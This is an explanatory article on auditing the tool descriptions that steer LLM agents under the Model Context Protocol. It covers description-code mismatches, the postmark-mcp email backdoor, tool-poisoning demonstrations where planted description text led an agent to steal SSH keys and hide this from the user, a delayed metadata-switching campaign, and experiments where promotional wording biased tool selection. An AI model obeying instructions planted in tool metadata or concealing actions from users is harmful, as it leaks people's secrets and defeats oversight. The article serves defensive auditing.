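# Auditing the Natural-Language Tool Descriptions That Shape LLM Agent Behaviour

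## What a language model sees of a tool

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model, which by itself only produces text, act on other software. The program gives the model a list of functions, called tools, such as a file search, a database query or a payment. It scans the model's output for a request to use a tool, known as a tool call. When it finds one, it runs the function and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

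A language model chooses among tools by reading each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the arguments it accepts. The model normally gets no other information about the tool, not even its code. A few sentences, usually written by the tool's author, therefore influence what an agent does with someone's files, money or mail. Auditing tool descriptions means checking how they steer models and whether they match what the tools do when they run, across thousands of tools by many authors.

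*How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, describes the cycle of a tool call. The application sends the user's message together with the tool definitions. If the model chooses to use a tool, its reply contains a structured block with the tool's name and a set of arguments. The application runs the operation, sends the output back in a new request, and repeats this until the model replies without calling a tool. Claude receives the developer's definition of the tool and the result of running it, but never the implementation.

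### One exchange, step by step

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, including tools written by strangers. In MCP, the host is the AI application, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code, and the server is the program that offers the tools. The host creates a separate component, called a client, to exchange messages with each server. Some servers run on the user's machine, like the filesystem server when the Claude Desktop application starts it. Others run on their owner's computers, like the server from the error-monitoring company Sentry. Most research on tool descriptions uses MCP because researchers can collect and compare its public servers.

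The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* walks through an exchange that involves a weather tool. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of definitions. This is everything in the weather tool's definition:

| Field | Content | Function |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | `weather_current` | Identifies the tool; a call must repeat it exactly |
| `title` | "Weather Information" | Labels the tool for people in the host's interface |
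| `description` | "Get current weather information for any location worldwide" | Gives the model the tool's purpose and, ideally, the occasions for using it |
| `inputSchema`: `location` | Text, required: "City name, address, or coordinates (latitude,longitude)" | Fixes the argument's type and explains what to put there |
| `inputSchema`: `units` | `metric`, `imperial` or `kelvin`, with `metric` as default: "Temperature units to use in response" | Restricts the argument to three values and supplies one if the model leaves it out |

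Software can enforce the schema. A call with `units` set to "celsius" violates the schema, and a program can reject it without knowing anything about weather. No comparable check exists for the description, where the author may write anything. The full specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also lets a tool include icons, an `outputSchema` that fixes the form of the result, and annotations that declare properties of the tool.

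Next, the host merges the definitions from all its servers into one list and makes them available to the model. MCP doesn't specify how. For Claude, Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template its API uses to build a system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes the conversation. The prompt starts with a statement that tools are available, followed by formatting rules and the tool definitions, and then the developer's own instructions. When a host passes MCP tools this way, text from a third-party server appears in the same block as the developer's instructions, and before them.

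Suppose the user now asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model picks `weather_current` and sets the location to "San Francisco" and the units to "imperial". The host identifies which server the tool belongs to, and the client sends that server a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The server then runs its code, which might look up a forecast but could just as easily write a file or contact another company, since its author can program it to do anything. In the overview's example, the server returns a line of text reporting 68°F, partly cloudy skies, a light west wind and 65% humidity. The host adds the line to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

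This account follows the 28 July 2026 version of the protocol. That version removed the opening handshake between client and server (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the first messages differ slightly from those in older accounts. The order of listing, choosing and calling tools is the same.

### Specification and instruction in one text

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) treat a tool's description as both a specification and a prompt. The description sets out the tool's expected behaviour and the limits on its arguments. The model also reads it while deciding what to do, so its wording shapes the decision.

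Anthropic's example of a good description, for a tool that looks up share prices, contains both factual claims and advice to the model. According to the description, the tool returns the latest trade price in US dollars, and the ticker symbol must belong to a company on a major US exchange. An auditor can check both claims against the code. The description also includes an instruction to use the tool when a user asks for the current or most recent price of a specific stock. Inspecting the code can't show this advice to be true or false. Anthropic's example of a poor description is a single sentence, "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The company calls detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool, but it is a vendor and gives no data to support this advice.

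In the MCP specification, the description also serves both people and models. The list of fields defines it as human-readable text about functionality. But for tools that store something between calls, such as a shopping basket, the guidance suggests stating in the description how long the basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account before creating one.

A tool description can fail in either of its two roles. An accurate description can leave it unclear when to call the tool or what to put in an argument, and a description that gets the model to call the tool can be false. Hasan and colleagues illustrate the first failure with a scenario in which an engineer at a financial institution connects a popular Yahoo Finance server to a leading model to answer questions about portfolios. During development, the agent handles simple requests well, such as the last month of prices. Days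 after launch, users begin to ask about particular times ("What happened around last March?"). Responses slow down and costs rise, and the logs show the model calling `get_historical_stock_prices` for spans of several years.

The cause is the tool's description, which documents an argument called `period` with a fixed menu of values from one day to the maximum available. The description also offers "start and end" as an alternative, but it doesn't list arguments with those names or give a date format. The model therefore uses `period`, the option described in full. A period counts back from the present, so to get data for a past March, the model has to fetch everything since then. The team then tries a fork, a modified copy of the server, whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` and gives their format as yyyy-mm-dd. With this description, the model requests only the dates it needs,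 which reduces the data volume, delay and cost.

The engineer is invented, and the authors give no measurements for the story, though they present the failure as common in real deployments. The repair also changed more than the wording. The fork's description drops `period`, and its code has to accept the new arguments, so the model was given a different interface as well as clearer prose. The mechanism is still easy to follow. Even if the original code could handle a start and an end date, the model had no reliable name or format for supplying them.

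### What the model cannot check

In the Yahoo Finance case the text was vague. A text can also be perfectly clear and wrong, and then the model has no means of finding out. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, put this formally. They treat a tool as four things: a name, a description, a schema and an implementation. The model has access to the first three, which they call the observable metadata $M$. Given a user's request $q$, it selects the tool

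$$t^* = \arg\max_{t} P(t \mid q, M_t)$$

that is, the tool most probable in the light of the request and the metadata. The implementation does not appear in the formula. Two tools with identical code and different descriptions can therefore fare differently, while two tools with identical metadata look the same to the model even if one of them deletes files. Wang and colleagues derive two kinds of error from this. The model may call nothing, because the right tool's description is too unspecific to match the request, or it may call the wrong tool, because some other description is broad or ambiguous enough to match better. The formula does simplify in one respect. It scores each tool on its own metadata, whereas a model usually reads many definitions together, so a change to one tool's text may also affect the chances of its neighbours.

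In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the same situation a visibility gap and also use a weather tool as their example. The tool's description mentions only a weather query, but the code also saves the city in a local usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had harmless reasons for this, such as improving later recommendations, but neither the user nor the model could have known about it from the description. MCP has no built-in mechanism for comparing a description with the code behind it. Shi and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in the metadata to steer the model. A mismatch can arise without an attacker, simply because a developer changed the code and didn't update the description.

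The model also learns little from the result of the call, because the server produces that too. In the weather case, the model would receive a correct report with no trace of the analytics event. If a tool has an output schema, the schema constrains only the form of the result, so one that requires the temperature to be a number accepts any number. A host can also limit what the model sees. The Model Context Protocol's guidance for client developers describes how the model can write a short script that calls several tools, which the host runs in an isolated environment, returning only the final output to the model. This greatly reduces the amount of text the model has to process, but the model doesn't see anything odd in the intermediate results.

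Human approval has a similar limit. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client show the arguments before sending them. The person can then notice that the agent is about to send a password to a weather tool, but neither the person nor the model can see what the tool does with the name of a city. If the server runs on its owner's computers, the host may have no code to inspect. If the server is open source and runs on the user's machine, somebody could read the code, and an agent with access to files could perhaps read it too, but no step in the exchange requires this.

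### Annotations, registries and skills

An annotation is an optional field in which a server declares a property of a tool. Four annotations take a yes or no value: whether the tool only reads, may destroy something, can be called again with no further effect, and deals with outside systems. A March post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) lists the defaults, which are cautious. A tool with no annotations is assumed to be able to make changes, possibly destructive, to be unsafe to repeat, and to be in contact with the outside world. However, annotations come from the same author as the description, and nothing guarantees that they are accurate. The specification requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server itself is trusted. Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a TypeScript reference entry, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations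 from an untrusted server.

A registry is a public catalogue of MCP servers, where developers look for tools to connect. Wang and colleagues count more than ten thousand public servers across GitHub and dedicated sites such as MCP.so, Glama, PulseMCP and Smithery. Any person or organisation can publish a server. Large companies list servers for their own products, but independent developers and research teams contribute most of the listings, so the quality of the descriptions varies.

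An agent skill is a folder containing an instruction file and often scripts. The agent loads it when the skill's short description matches the task, so this description works much like a tool's. The instruction file can also declare which MCP servers the skill needs, and the host can wait to connect to them until the agent invokes the skill.

### Loading definitions on demand

Tool definitions take up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the definitions from a typical set of five servers at about 55,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) before any work begins, and reports that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool once it has more than 30 to 50 to choose from. Some hosts therefore withhold most definitions and give the model a search function. When the model needs a capability,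 it searches the catalogue, and the three to five matching definitions enter its context. Anthropic says this typically reduces the space definitions take up by over 85 percent. The method is now common. Anthropic turns it on by default in its kit for building agents, and GitHub uses it in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent.

Tool search changes when the model reads a definition, but the model still has only the definition to go by. Hasan and colleagues note that it still relies on descriptions. The wording now also affects whether the search finds the tool. Anthropic's search covers tool names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions, and one variant matches a character pattern that the model supplies. If nothing in a tool's text matches the pattern, that search does not return the tool, even if the tool would have suited the task. Anthropic therefore advises developers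 to write descriptions that include the words users would use for the task.

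## Why tool descriptions get less review than code

No published study appears to compare how developers review tool descriptions with how they review code. The claim that descriptions get less review is an inference from research on similar texts, mainly prompts and agent skills, and from how MCP software handles descriptions. The inference is reasonable, but some parts are much better supported than others. The code in these projects also gets less checking than one might assume.

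### What repositories show

The most direct evidence on how developers record such changes is about prompts, the instructions they write into programs that call a language model. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traced 1,262 prompt changes through the histories of 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. Of the 931 commit messages in the dataset, only 204 (21.9 percent) mentioned a prompt. Most of those were general, such as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts", and only 62 specified what had changed or why.

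A vague message gives a reviewer little to go on, but it doesn't prove that nobody read the change. The study has no matching figure for code, and developers often leave small code edits out of their messages too. Its evidence on testing is stronger. Tafreshipour and colleagues tried to run prompts from 101 projects before and after documented changes, but only 7 projects had suitable tests or example inputs. They also confirmed 15 changes that left a prompt inconsistent. In one, a developer told the model to write code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400 but left a closing line that asked for the next 400, which a second reader would probably have noticed.

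Hereiz, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins*, studied text closer to tool descriptions, using 77,773 commits to plugins for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Plugins can contain skills, commands and settings for MCP servers, and much of their content is text that the model reads. Commits conventionally carry a label for their type, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a repair or "docs" for documentation. Where developers hadn't added a label, the researchers used a language model to assign one.

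The researchers read 50 of the "docs" commits. In 37 of them, the developer had changed instructions that the model reads while it works, and the other 13 changed documents for people. When a language model sorted all 8,007 "docs" commits by what they changed, it classified 16 percent as documentation and most of the rest as fixes or new features. A team that approves documentation changes with little review may therefore also approve changes to its agent's behaviour with little review. The study did not measure how closely anyone reviewed the commits, so it is unknown whether teams do this.

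About 0.5 percent of commits were labelled as tests, and few of those tested the text. In a sample of 50, only 7 added cases to check how the model behaves. Another 14 tested the plugins' scripts, and 24 touched a plugin only incidentally.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sampled test functions from 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications. In the applications, 149 of 382 sampled tests (39 percent) targeted tools and related parts such as parsers and databases, while about 1 percent targeted prompts. Part of this gap is expected, because a prompt is usually much smaller than the code around it. The study doesn't count tool descriptions separately, so a test in the "tools" group might examine a description, though a test that only calls the tool's function would not.

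Tests of agent code also have large gaps. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the code in ten widely used agent systems the developers' own tests run. On average, the tests ran 49 percent of all lines and 44 percent of lines in code that depends on the model's output, such as the part that carries out tool calls. The study also planted small faults in this model-dependent code. The tests caught a third of them on average, ranging from 71 percent for Kimi Code to under 4 percent for RD-Agent. People may review code that no test runs, so these figures don't measure review as a whole. Still, a tool description tested only as much as some of this code would hardly be tested at all.

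### From docstring to tool description

In Python, a programmer can place a short text, known as a docstring, at the top of a function to explain it to other programmers. The docstring normally has no effect on what the function does. With MCP's software development kit (SDK) for Python, however, it can become the description that a model reads:

```python
@mcp.tool()
async def get_weather(city: str):
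    """Get the current weather for a city."""
```

The first line registers the function as a tool. The developer could have put a description in the brackets but left them empty, so the SDK uses the docstring, as Shi and colleagues explain. A note written for other developers therefore reaches the model without anyone separately deciding to send it. Later edits to the docstring also change the model's input, but a reviewer who doesn't know this would see only a change to a comment.

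If the developer writes neither a description nor a docstring, the SDK publishes the tool with no description. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 such tools among the 19,200 they extracted from 2,214 Python servers, or 11.3 percent. They suggest that some developers don't understand where the SDK gets its descriptions, which is plausible but a guess. The figure shows that developers can publish a tool without passing even the simplest check, that a description exists, but not how much care they put into describing the other 17,030.

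### What compilers, tests and scanners check

A compiler checks that code follows the rules of its language, but it accepts any text as a tool description, even a false one. One tool on the servers that Shi and colleagues examined was described as offering local weather forecasts, but its code looked up exchange rates. Such a tool can run without an error, and it would pass an ordinary test that supplies two currencies and expects a rate, because the test never refers to the description.

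To catch the mistake, a test would have to compare the description with the code, or give the description to a model and see which tool it calls. The second kind of test is harder to write than an ordinary one because a model may respond differently to the same request. Developers have software for grading such variable output, but they seldom use it. In the 2025 sample by Hasan and colleagues, 1.1 percent of tests in applications and none in frameworks used DeepEval, which can use one model to judge another's answers.

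People therefore have to keep text and code consistent by hand. Hereiz and colleagues examined 64 accepted changes in which a developer had edited both a skill's script and its text. In 50 of them, the developer edited the text because the script had changed, for example to tell the agent about a new option. But the sample includes only changes where developers edited both, so it can't show how often they forget to update the text.

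Security scanners for code don't make up for the lack of review. Shi and colleagues ran two of them, Semgrep and Bandit, on 197 real tools that human reviewers had confirmed didn't match their descriptions. Semgrep flagged 5 and Bandit 34. The researchers also created several kinds of mismatch artificially, with 40 tools for each kind. Bandit flagged 31 of the tools that sent data elsewhere without disclosing it, but only 1 of those that did a different job from the one described. This is probably because sending data out involves operations that a scanner can recognise as risky, whereas code that looks up an exchange rate is harmless and is wrong only if the description says it does something else. Both scanners were designed to find insecure code, not inaccurate descriptions.

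### Authors and deployers

The person who writes a description often has no contact with the people whose agents use it. Wang and colleagues describe an MCP ecosystem in which developers connect other people's servers to their own agents, and people without technical training then use them through a chat assistant. The writer may not know which model will receive the description or which other tools will appear with it.

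*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026), the Model Context Protocol's March post on annotations, notes that users routinely combine tools from several servers. A tool that reads private files may be safe until the same agent also has a tool that sends messages. The post concludes that risk belongs to the whole session in which an agent has these tools together. An author who reviews one server can't assess all the combinations, and a deployer who could assess them didn't write the descriptions.

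Wang and colleagues attribute the many flaws they found in the text of 10,831 servers to a "code-first, description-last" habit. Their explanation is plausible, but the flaws alone don't show whether developers wrote the descriptions last or whether anyone reviewed them. Older habits may also contribute. Shi and colleagues point out that most software descriptions have been written for people, such as users deciding whether to install an app. People can sometimes make up for a poor description with experience and common sense, but a model's actions depend directly on the description.

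Deployers do have other safeguards. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars each. In 127 of them, extensions such as MCP servers, plugins and skills could give the model new tools. Of these, 119 had some form of approval or authorisation, and 97 had permission or policy controls. Such controls can limit the damage from a tool with a false description, but they don't correct the description. The researchers checked only whether safeguards were present and didn't test whether they worked. They also found few tests of tool use under attack or across several steps.

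### What the protocol asks of clients

Clients can still make some use of annotations, despite the specification's rule against trusting those from untrusted servers. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, uses them to help decide when to ask the user for approval. A malicious server could mark a destructive tool as read-only, but for security Codex CLI relies on a sandbox that restricts what programs can do on the user's machine.

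Annotations carry no signature and no third party checks them, according to an article on DEV Community, a site where programmers publish posts. The rule about trust requires the client to be cautious but doesn't supply the missing check. It also applies trust to the whole server, so a client that trusts a well-known company's server may accept all its annotations, including any that a developer there got wrong by accident.

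Clients can't treat descriptions with the same distrust, because the model needs them to choose a tool. Human approval doesn't solve this, since a user who sees only the arguments could approve many calls without ever reading the tool's description.

A change in the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol should make review easier. According to the revision's change list (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the list of tools that a server returns no longer varies between connections, so an auditor and a user should not receive different lists just because they connect separately. This depends on servers following the specification, and a server's tools can still change over time.

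### Testing metadata before release

OpenAI's *Optimize Metadata*, a guide for developers who offer tools in ChatGPT and Codex, describes a procedure for reviewing tool metadata. The developer first assembles a fixed set of requests: direct requests that name the product, indirect requests that describe what the user wants without naming it, and requests that another tool should handle. For each request, the developer writes down what the model should do.

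The developer then connects the server to ChatGPT in developer mode, runs all the requests and records which tool the model picked and with what arguments. The guide asks developers to measure precision (whether the right tool ran) and recall (whether the tool ran when it should have). If the model chooses wrongly, the developer revises the text and repeats the test. The guide recommends changing one field at a time, to show which edit made the difference, and keeping a dated log of revisions and results. Developers should also show reviewers the exact changes before release, to catch ambiguous wording. After release, they should check tool call records every week and rerun the requests from time to time, especially after adding tools.

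This is close to how careful teams test code, but it differs in who checks and what they check. The guide doesn't name anyone outside the developer's team who confirms that the tests took place. Developers also have an interest in having their tools called, although OpenAI tells them to prevent unwanted calls before trying to increase wanted ones.

The tests also measure only whether a description leads the model to the right tool, not whether the description is true. The guide tells developers not to mark a tool as read-only if it changes data or sends any outside the conversation, but no step in the procedure checks that label against the code. The weather tool that quietly reports each city to an analytics service could pass every request in the set.

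Shi and colleagues want registries and marketplaces to provide the missing review of tool descriptions. Publishers of high-impact tools would supply evidence that their descriptions match the code. Reviewers would reject clear mismatches and descriptions that omit serious side effects, and the registry would show users which tools had passed.

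## Reported failures traced to tool descriptions

The published cases range from a search tool that returned worse results than it should have to an email tool that copied messages to a stranger. Some descriptions were false, some left out important information, and in the poisoning cases the description itself was the attack. The evidence also varies, with only two cases involving products that real users had installed. The others are demonstrations, attempted attacks with no confirmed victim, or code that researchers read without watching an agent run it.

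### An unwanted year in search queries

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched Claude's web search tool, Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which biased the search results and made the tool perform worse. Anthropic says it corrected this by improving the tool's description. The one-sentence account doesn't include the old or new wording, or any figures from before or after the change.

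The harm presumably came from the way search engines match words. The year is irrelevant to a question about how vaccines work, but with "2025" in the query, pages that mention 2025 would tend to rank above better ones that don't.

Claude had called the right tool and the tool had run without an error, so a test that recorded only the choice of tool would have missed the fault, which was in an argument. One odd query could pass for chance, so someone would have to read many queries to see the pattern. Anthropic presents the case as an example of what developers can learn from tool call records. Elsewhere on the page, it advises them to read the raw transcripts as well, because a model's own account of its steps can leave out the important part. OpenAI's procedure for testing metadata, which records arguments, could also have caught the fault before launch if some of the test requests had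 nothing to do with dates.

It is less clear that the description caused the problem. The habit may well have come from the model's training, in which case the original description only failed to counteract it. Developers can edit a description in minutes but can't easily retrain a model, so they will often fix a fault by editing the description, even if the fault began elsewhere.

### Tools that interfere with each other

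Failures can occur even when every description is adequate, if a host loads several servers at once. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a 2025 research post, uses "tool-space interference" for cases where reasonable tools or agents make the whole system less effective when combined. The agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

The post's main example is a thought experiment about Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share the work, including one that browses the web and another that runs commands in a terminal. If a developer adds an agent equipped with GitHub's MCP server, the system has three ways to work with GitHub: visit the website, run a `git` command or call the new server. Each works on its own, but they don't share state. Switching to another branch (a parallel version of the code) in the browser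 leaves the terminal on the old one, and permission to use the MCP server doesn't log the browser in. If one agent switches branches on the website and another then edits files in the terminal, the edits go to the wrong branch. Microsoft reports no run in which this happened.

The post has firmer evidence that tools overlap. Its researchers launched servers from two registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and kept 1,470 after removing duplicates and servers that were empty or wouldn't start. They found name collisions among 775 tools. The most common shared name was `search`, on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. OpenAI's kit for building agents already raises an error when two servers offer tools with the same name, and Claude Code adds a prefix to tell them apart.

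A prefix helps less when tools have different names that mean the same thing. The survey found `websearch`, `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `search_google`, among others. A model that has several of these must tell them apart by their descriptions, and whoever wrote each description probably never saw the others.

The survey counted collisions across whole registries, so it doesn't show how often one person installs two servers that clash. A host could check this for its own users by comparing the names and descriptions in its merged tool list, then running test requests with all the servers loaded. An audit that checks servers one at a time will miss these collisions. Microsoft wants MCP to adopt formal namespaces to keep each server's tool names separate, and wants developers to publish which models and clients they tested their servers with.

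### An order without confirmation and an echo with a key

In their survey of Python servers, Shi and colleagues found two tools whose descriptions misstate what the code does. One places orders on an exchange called MAX. Its description includes the sentence "A confirmation prompt requires explicit user approval before execution." The code contains no prompt and submits the order directly. A model that relies on the description could call the tool to prepare an order for the user to approve or refuse. A user who had read the description might also see no danger in letting the agent call the tool freely.

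The author may have written the sentence in good faith. Many hosts ask the user for approval before running a tool, and the sentence may refer to that dialog. It would then be false in any host where the user has turned the dialog off. The server can't control that setting, so its author can't guarantee the safeguard in the description.

An ordinary test or a scanner for insecure code would probably miss the mismatch, since the tool's purpose is to place orders. Shi and colleagues found it by having a language model compare the description with the code, and then inspected the case by hand. A live test could also find it if the tester started from the description, used an account with no real money, and checked whether any order reached the exchange before someone approved it.

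The other tool's description is "Echo a message as a tool." It returns the message but also adds the value of `SECRET_KEY`, an environment variable. Server operators use these variables to keep settings outside the code, often including passwords or access keys. The function looks like a programming exercise, and Shi and colleagues don't report that anyone ran it with a real key. If somebody did, the key would enter the conversation and reach the company that runs the model, and perhaps also the host's logs and the next tool the agent called.

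This leak is much easier to find than the one in the weather tool that reports queries to an analytics service, because the secret appears in the result and one trial call is enough to reveal it. Even on a machine where the variable isn't set, the reply would contain "KEY" followed by "None", which should make a tester curious. A model might also notice the key, but only once the key was already in the model's context.

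The researchers inferred the consequences from the code and did not observe an agent using either tool. The inference is safe for the echo tool, which returns the key, if there is one, on every call. For the exchange tool, the outcome depends on the host and on how strongly one sentence influences the model.

### An email server that turned malicious

The postmark-mcp case involved real users and a deliberate theft. On 15 September 2025, a developer uploaded a package of that name to npm, the main public registry of JavaScript code. The package let an agent send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no part in the upload. The developer had copied the code and name of Postmark's official MCP server, which the company kept on GitHub and had never published on npm. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, with one added line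 that sent a blind copy of outgoing mail to an outside address.

The tool's metadata apparently didn't change. *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025), by the security company Snyk, compares version 1.0.15 with version 1.0.18 and identifies the new line as the only notable difference. Snyk also printed the full source of the later version, in which the `sendEmail` tool has no free-text description. A model would have had only the tool's name and short notes on its arguments, such as "Recipient email address" and "Email subject".

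The tool had no argument for blind copies, because its code added the blind-copy address itself. A user who inspected and approved every call would therefore have seen the right recipient and the right message. After sending, the tool returned a success message that repeated the recipient and subject but omitted the blind copy.

Accounts of the damage vary. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, reported 1,500 downloads of the package a week. It assumed that a fifth of these were in active use and estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, figures it calls guesswork. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total, and not every download is necessarily a user. Both say the server copied every email, but in the source code that Snyk published, only `sendEmail` contains the line that does this. A second tool, which sends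 mail from templates, does not.

Koi warns that a tool like this can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. On Snyk's timeline, this one was harmless for only two days, during which the developer released 15 versions. OSV's public record of the package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, and it was gone from npm by 25 September, but copies already installed kept working.

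Koi's software had flagged version 1.0.16 because the package's behaviour had changed. Anyone comparing the code of the two versions, or the code with the metadata, could have seen the new line. A test email would also have revealed the change if the tester had checked Postmark's record of the message instead of the tool's reply. But someone reviewing only the metadata would have found nothing, even with a saved copy of the earlier version.

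A simpler check was to ask who had published the package. Microsoft (2026), in its guidance on attacks through MCP tools, advises organisations to keep a list of approved publishers and servers and to enable only the tools an agent needs. The postmark-mcp package would have failed such a review once someone asked Postmark and learned that the company had not published it.

The line of code caused the harm, and it would have done the same in an email program that no model used. The metadata was incomplete, but a better description would not have helped, since a thief has no reason to disclose the copy.

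### Instructions planted in the description

Tool poisoning is the reverse of the postmark-mcp case, because a tool's description can cause harm even when its code is harmless. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) was the first public report of it. The researchers wrote a tool whose code only adds two numbers. After a statement of this function, its description contains instructions for the model to read private files on the user's machine, pass their contents along in a spare argument and keep this from the user.

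The researchers connected the tool to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The agent read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and a settings file that can hold passwords for other services. It then sent both to the server in a request to add numbers. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog showed a simplified summary, and even the expanded view did not show the stolen key.

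In a second experiment, the agent didn't have to call the malicious tool. The researchers loaded it alongside a trusted server for sending email and gave it a description that misstated how the email tool worked. The agent then sent all mail to the attacker's address, even when the user had named a different recipient. Only the trusted tool appeared in the visible record of the conversation. The result resembles that of the postmark-mcp backdoor, but this attack didn't require altering the email server.

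A person who read the full description would have spotted either attack at once, whereas a search for insecure code would have found only code that adds numbers. Invariant Labs therefore recommended that clients show users the same text that the model receives. It also warned that a server can change a description after the user has approved it, which it called a rug pull. To guard against this, it proposed storing a hash of the approved text, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

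These demonstrations targeted the researchers' own machines, but attackers have since tried similar attacks on other people. In *SANDWORM_MODE*, Raj (2026) analysed a group of npm packages with names resembling those of popular ones. The malicious packages installed a malicious MCP server and registered it in coding assistants such as Cursor. SC Media reported that the team that first described the campaign thought its makers were probably still testing it.

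A campaign from August 2026 is better documented, and it used the delayed change that Invariant Labs had warned about. *Deadbugz*, a report for Pillar Security (Fogel, 2026), describes a server called productivity-suite with two tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. Both had ordinary descriptions and worked as described. The server counted each client's calls and returned different metadata once the count reached three. The new text instructed the agent to search the user's machine for passwords and access keys and to conceal the search.

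Pillar's researchers triggered the switch with harmless text requests and matched what they received to the server's public source code. They traced the server's distribution to one GitHub account, which had sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes to other people's projects) within 74 minutes on 10 August. Seventeen of them would have added the server to a project's MCP settings. When the researchers reviewed the requests, 19 were closed and four were open. None had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism, and Fogel identifies no victims.

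A reviewer who connected to this server, read the tool list and perhaps tried each tool once would have approved it. A longer trial would have exposed the switch, but another attacker could set a higher count. Fogel recommends that clients store a fingerprint of the tool definitions at approval, compare it with what the server later returns, and ask the user to approve them again if anything has changed. This check would have caught the switch at any count, provided the client ran it before the new text reached the model.

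### How common, and caused by what

These reports can't show how common such failures are, because a rate requires a count of all the tools or calls that could have failed, and a case report covers only one that did. The published cases are also unlikely to be representative. Security companies look for attacks and have a commercial reason to publicise them. Koi ends its account by promoting its own product, and Snyk recommends its scanner for planted instructions while acknowledging that this attack was a backdoor in the code. No one has a similar reason to publicise duller failures. Claude's unwanted year became known because a company read its own records and mentioned it in a post about something else. Many agents may be sending slightly bad arguments to badly described tools without anyone checking.

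The cases also do little to isolate the description as the cause. That would require two sets of runs that differ only in the description, with the same model, requests and code. Anthropic changed the description but published no measurements and may have changed other things at the same time. In Invariant Labs' first experiment, the theft also depended on the agent having access to private files and on a dialog that hid the arguments. Invariant Labs shows that the attacks succeeded but doesn't report how many attempts they took or how often the agent resisted.

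## Experiments on how wording changes which tool a model picks

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of a description by having models choose between a tool and a copy of it with a different description.

The researchers took test cases from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which each case consists of a user's request and the one tool needed to answer it. They added a second tool to each case, with the same arguments and name except for a digit at the end of the name. One tool kept the original description and the other was given an edited version. The model could call either tool, both or neither.

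The study's main measure is a tool's correct usage rate, the share of cases in which the model calls that tool at least once with the right arguments and never with wrong ones. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first correctly in 80.2 percent of cases and the second in 13.6 percent. The second figure overstates how often GPT-4.1 chose the second tool over the first, because it often called both. It used at least one tool correctly in 81.0 percent of cases, so the second was the only one it used correctly in just 0.8 percent.

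With a bias this large, an edit to the tool listed first would appear to have a large effect even if it had none. Faghih and colleagues therefore ran every case twice, once in each order. Averaged over both orders, two identical tools would each score about 47 percent with GPT-4.1, which is the baseline for the edits.

### What the edits did

The single edit with the largest effect added a sentence that called the tool "the most effective function for this purpose" and said it "should be called whenever possible". GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3 percent of cases and the original in 10.5 percent, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The first half of the sentence alone gave a ratio of 4.4 to 1, and the second half alone gave 3 to 1.

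The table compares this sentence with other edits, for GPT-4.1 and for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each cell gives the edited tool's correct usage rate, then the original tool's.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, call whenever possible | 78.3% / 10.5% | 66.9% / 8.5% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% |
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% |
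| "Trusted by over 100,000 users worldwide." | 57.9% / 45.0% | 38.2% / 37.8% |
| Longer rewrite | 49.4% / 37.4% | 38.2% / 38.0% |
| Added usage example | 47.3% / 41.9% | 46.7% / 29.3% |
| Several of these edits combined | 75.6% / 6.2% | 69.6% / 6.2% |

Claims about maintenance, famous companies and user numbers changed which tool GPT-4.1 picked, although it had no way to check them. The company names and user numbers did not affect Qwen2.5-7B's choices, but a usage example, which at least shows how to call the tool, affected them more than it affected GPT-4.1's.

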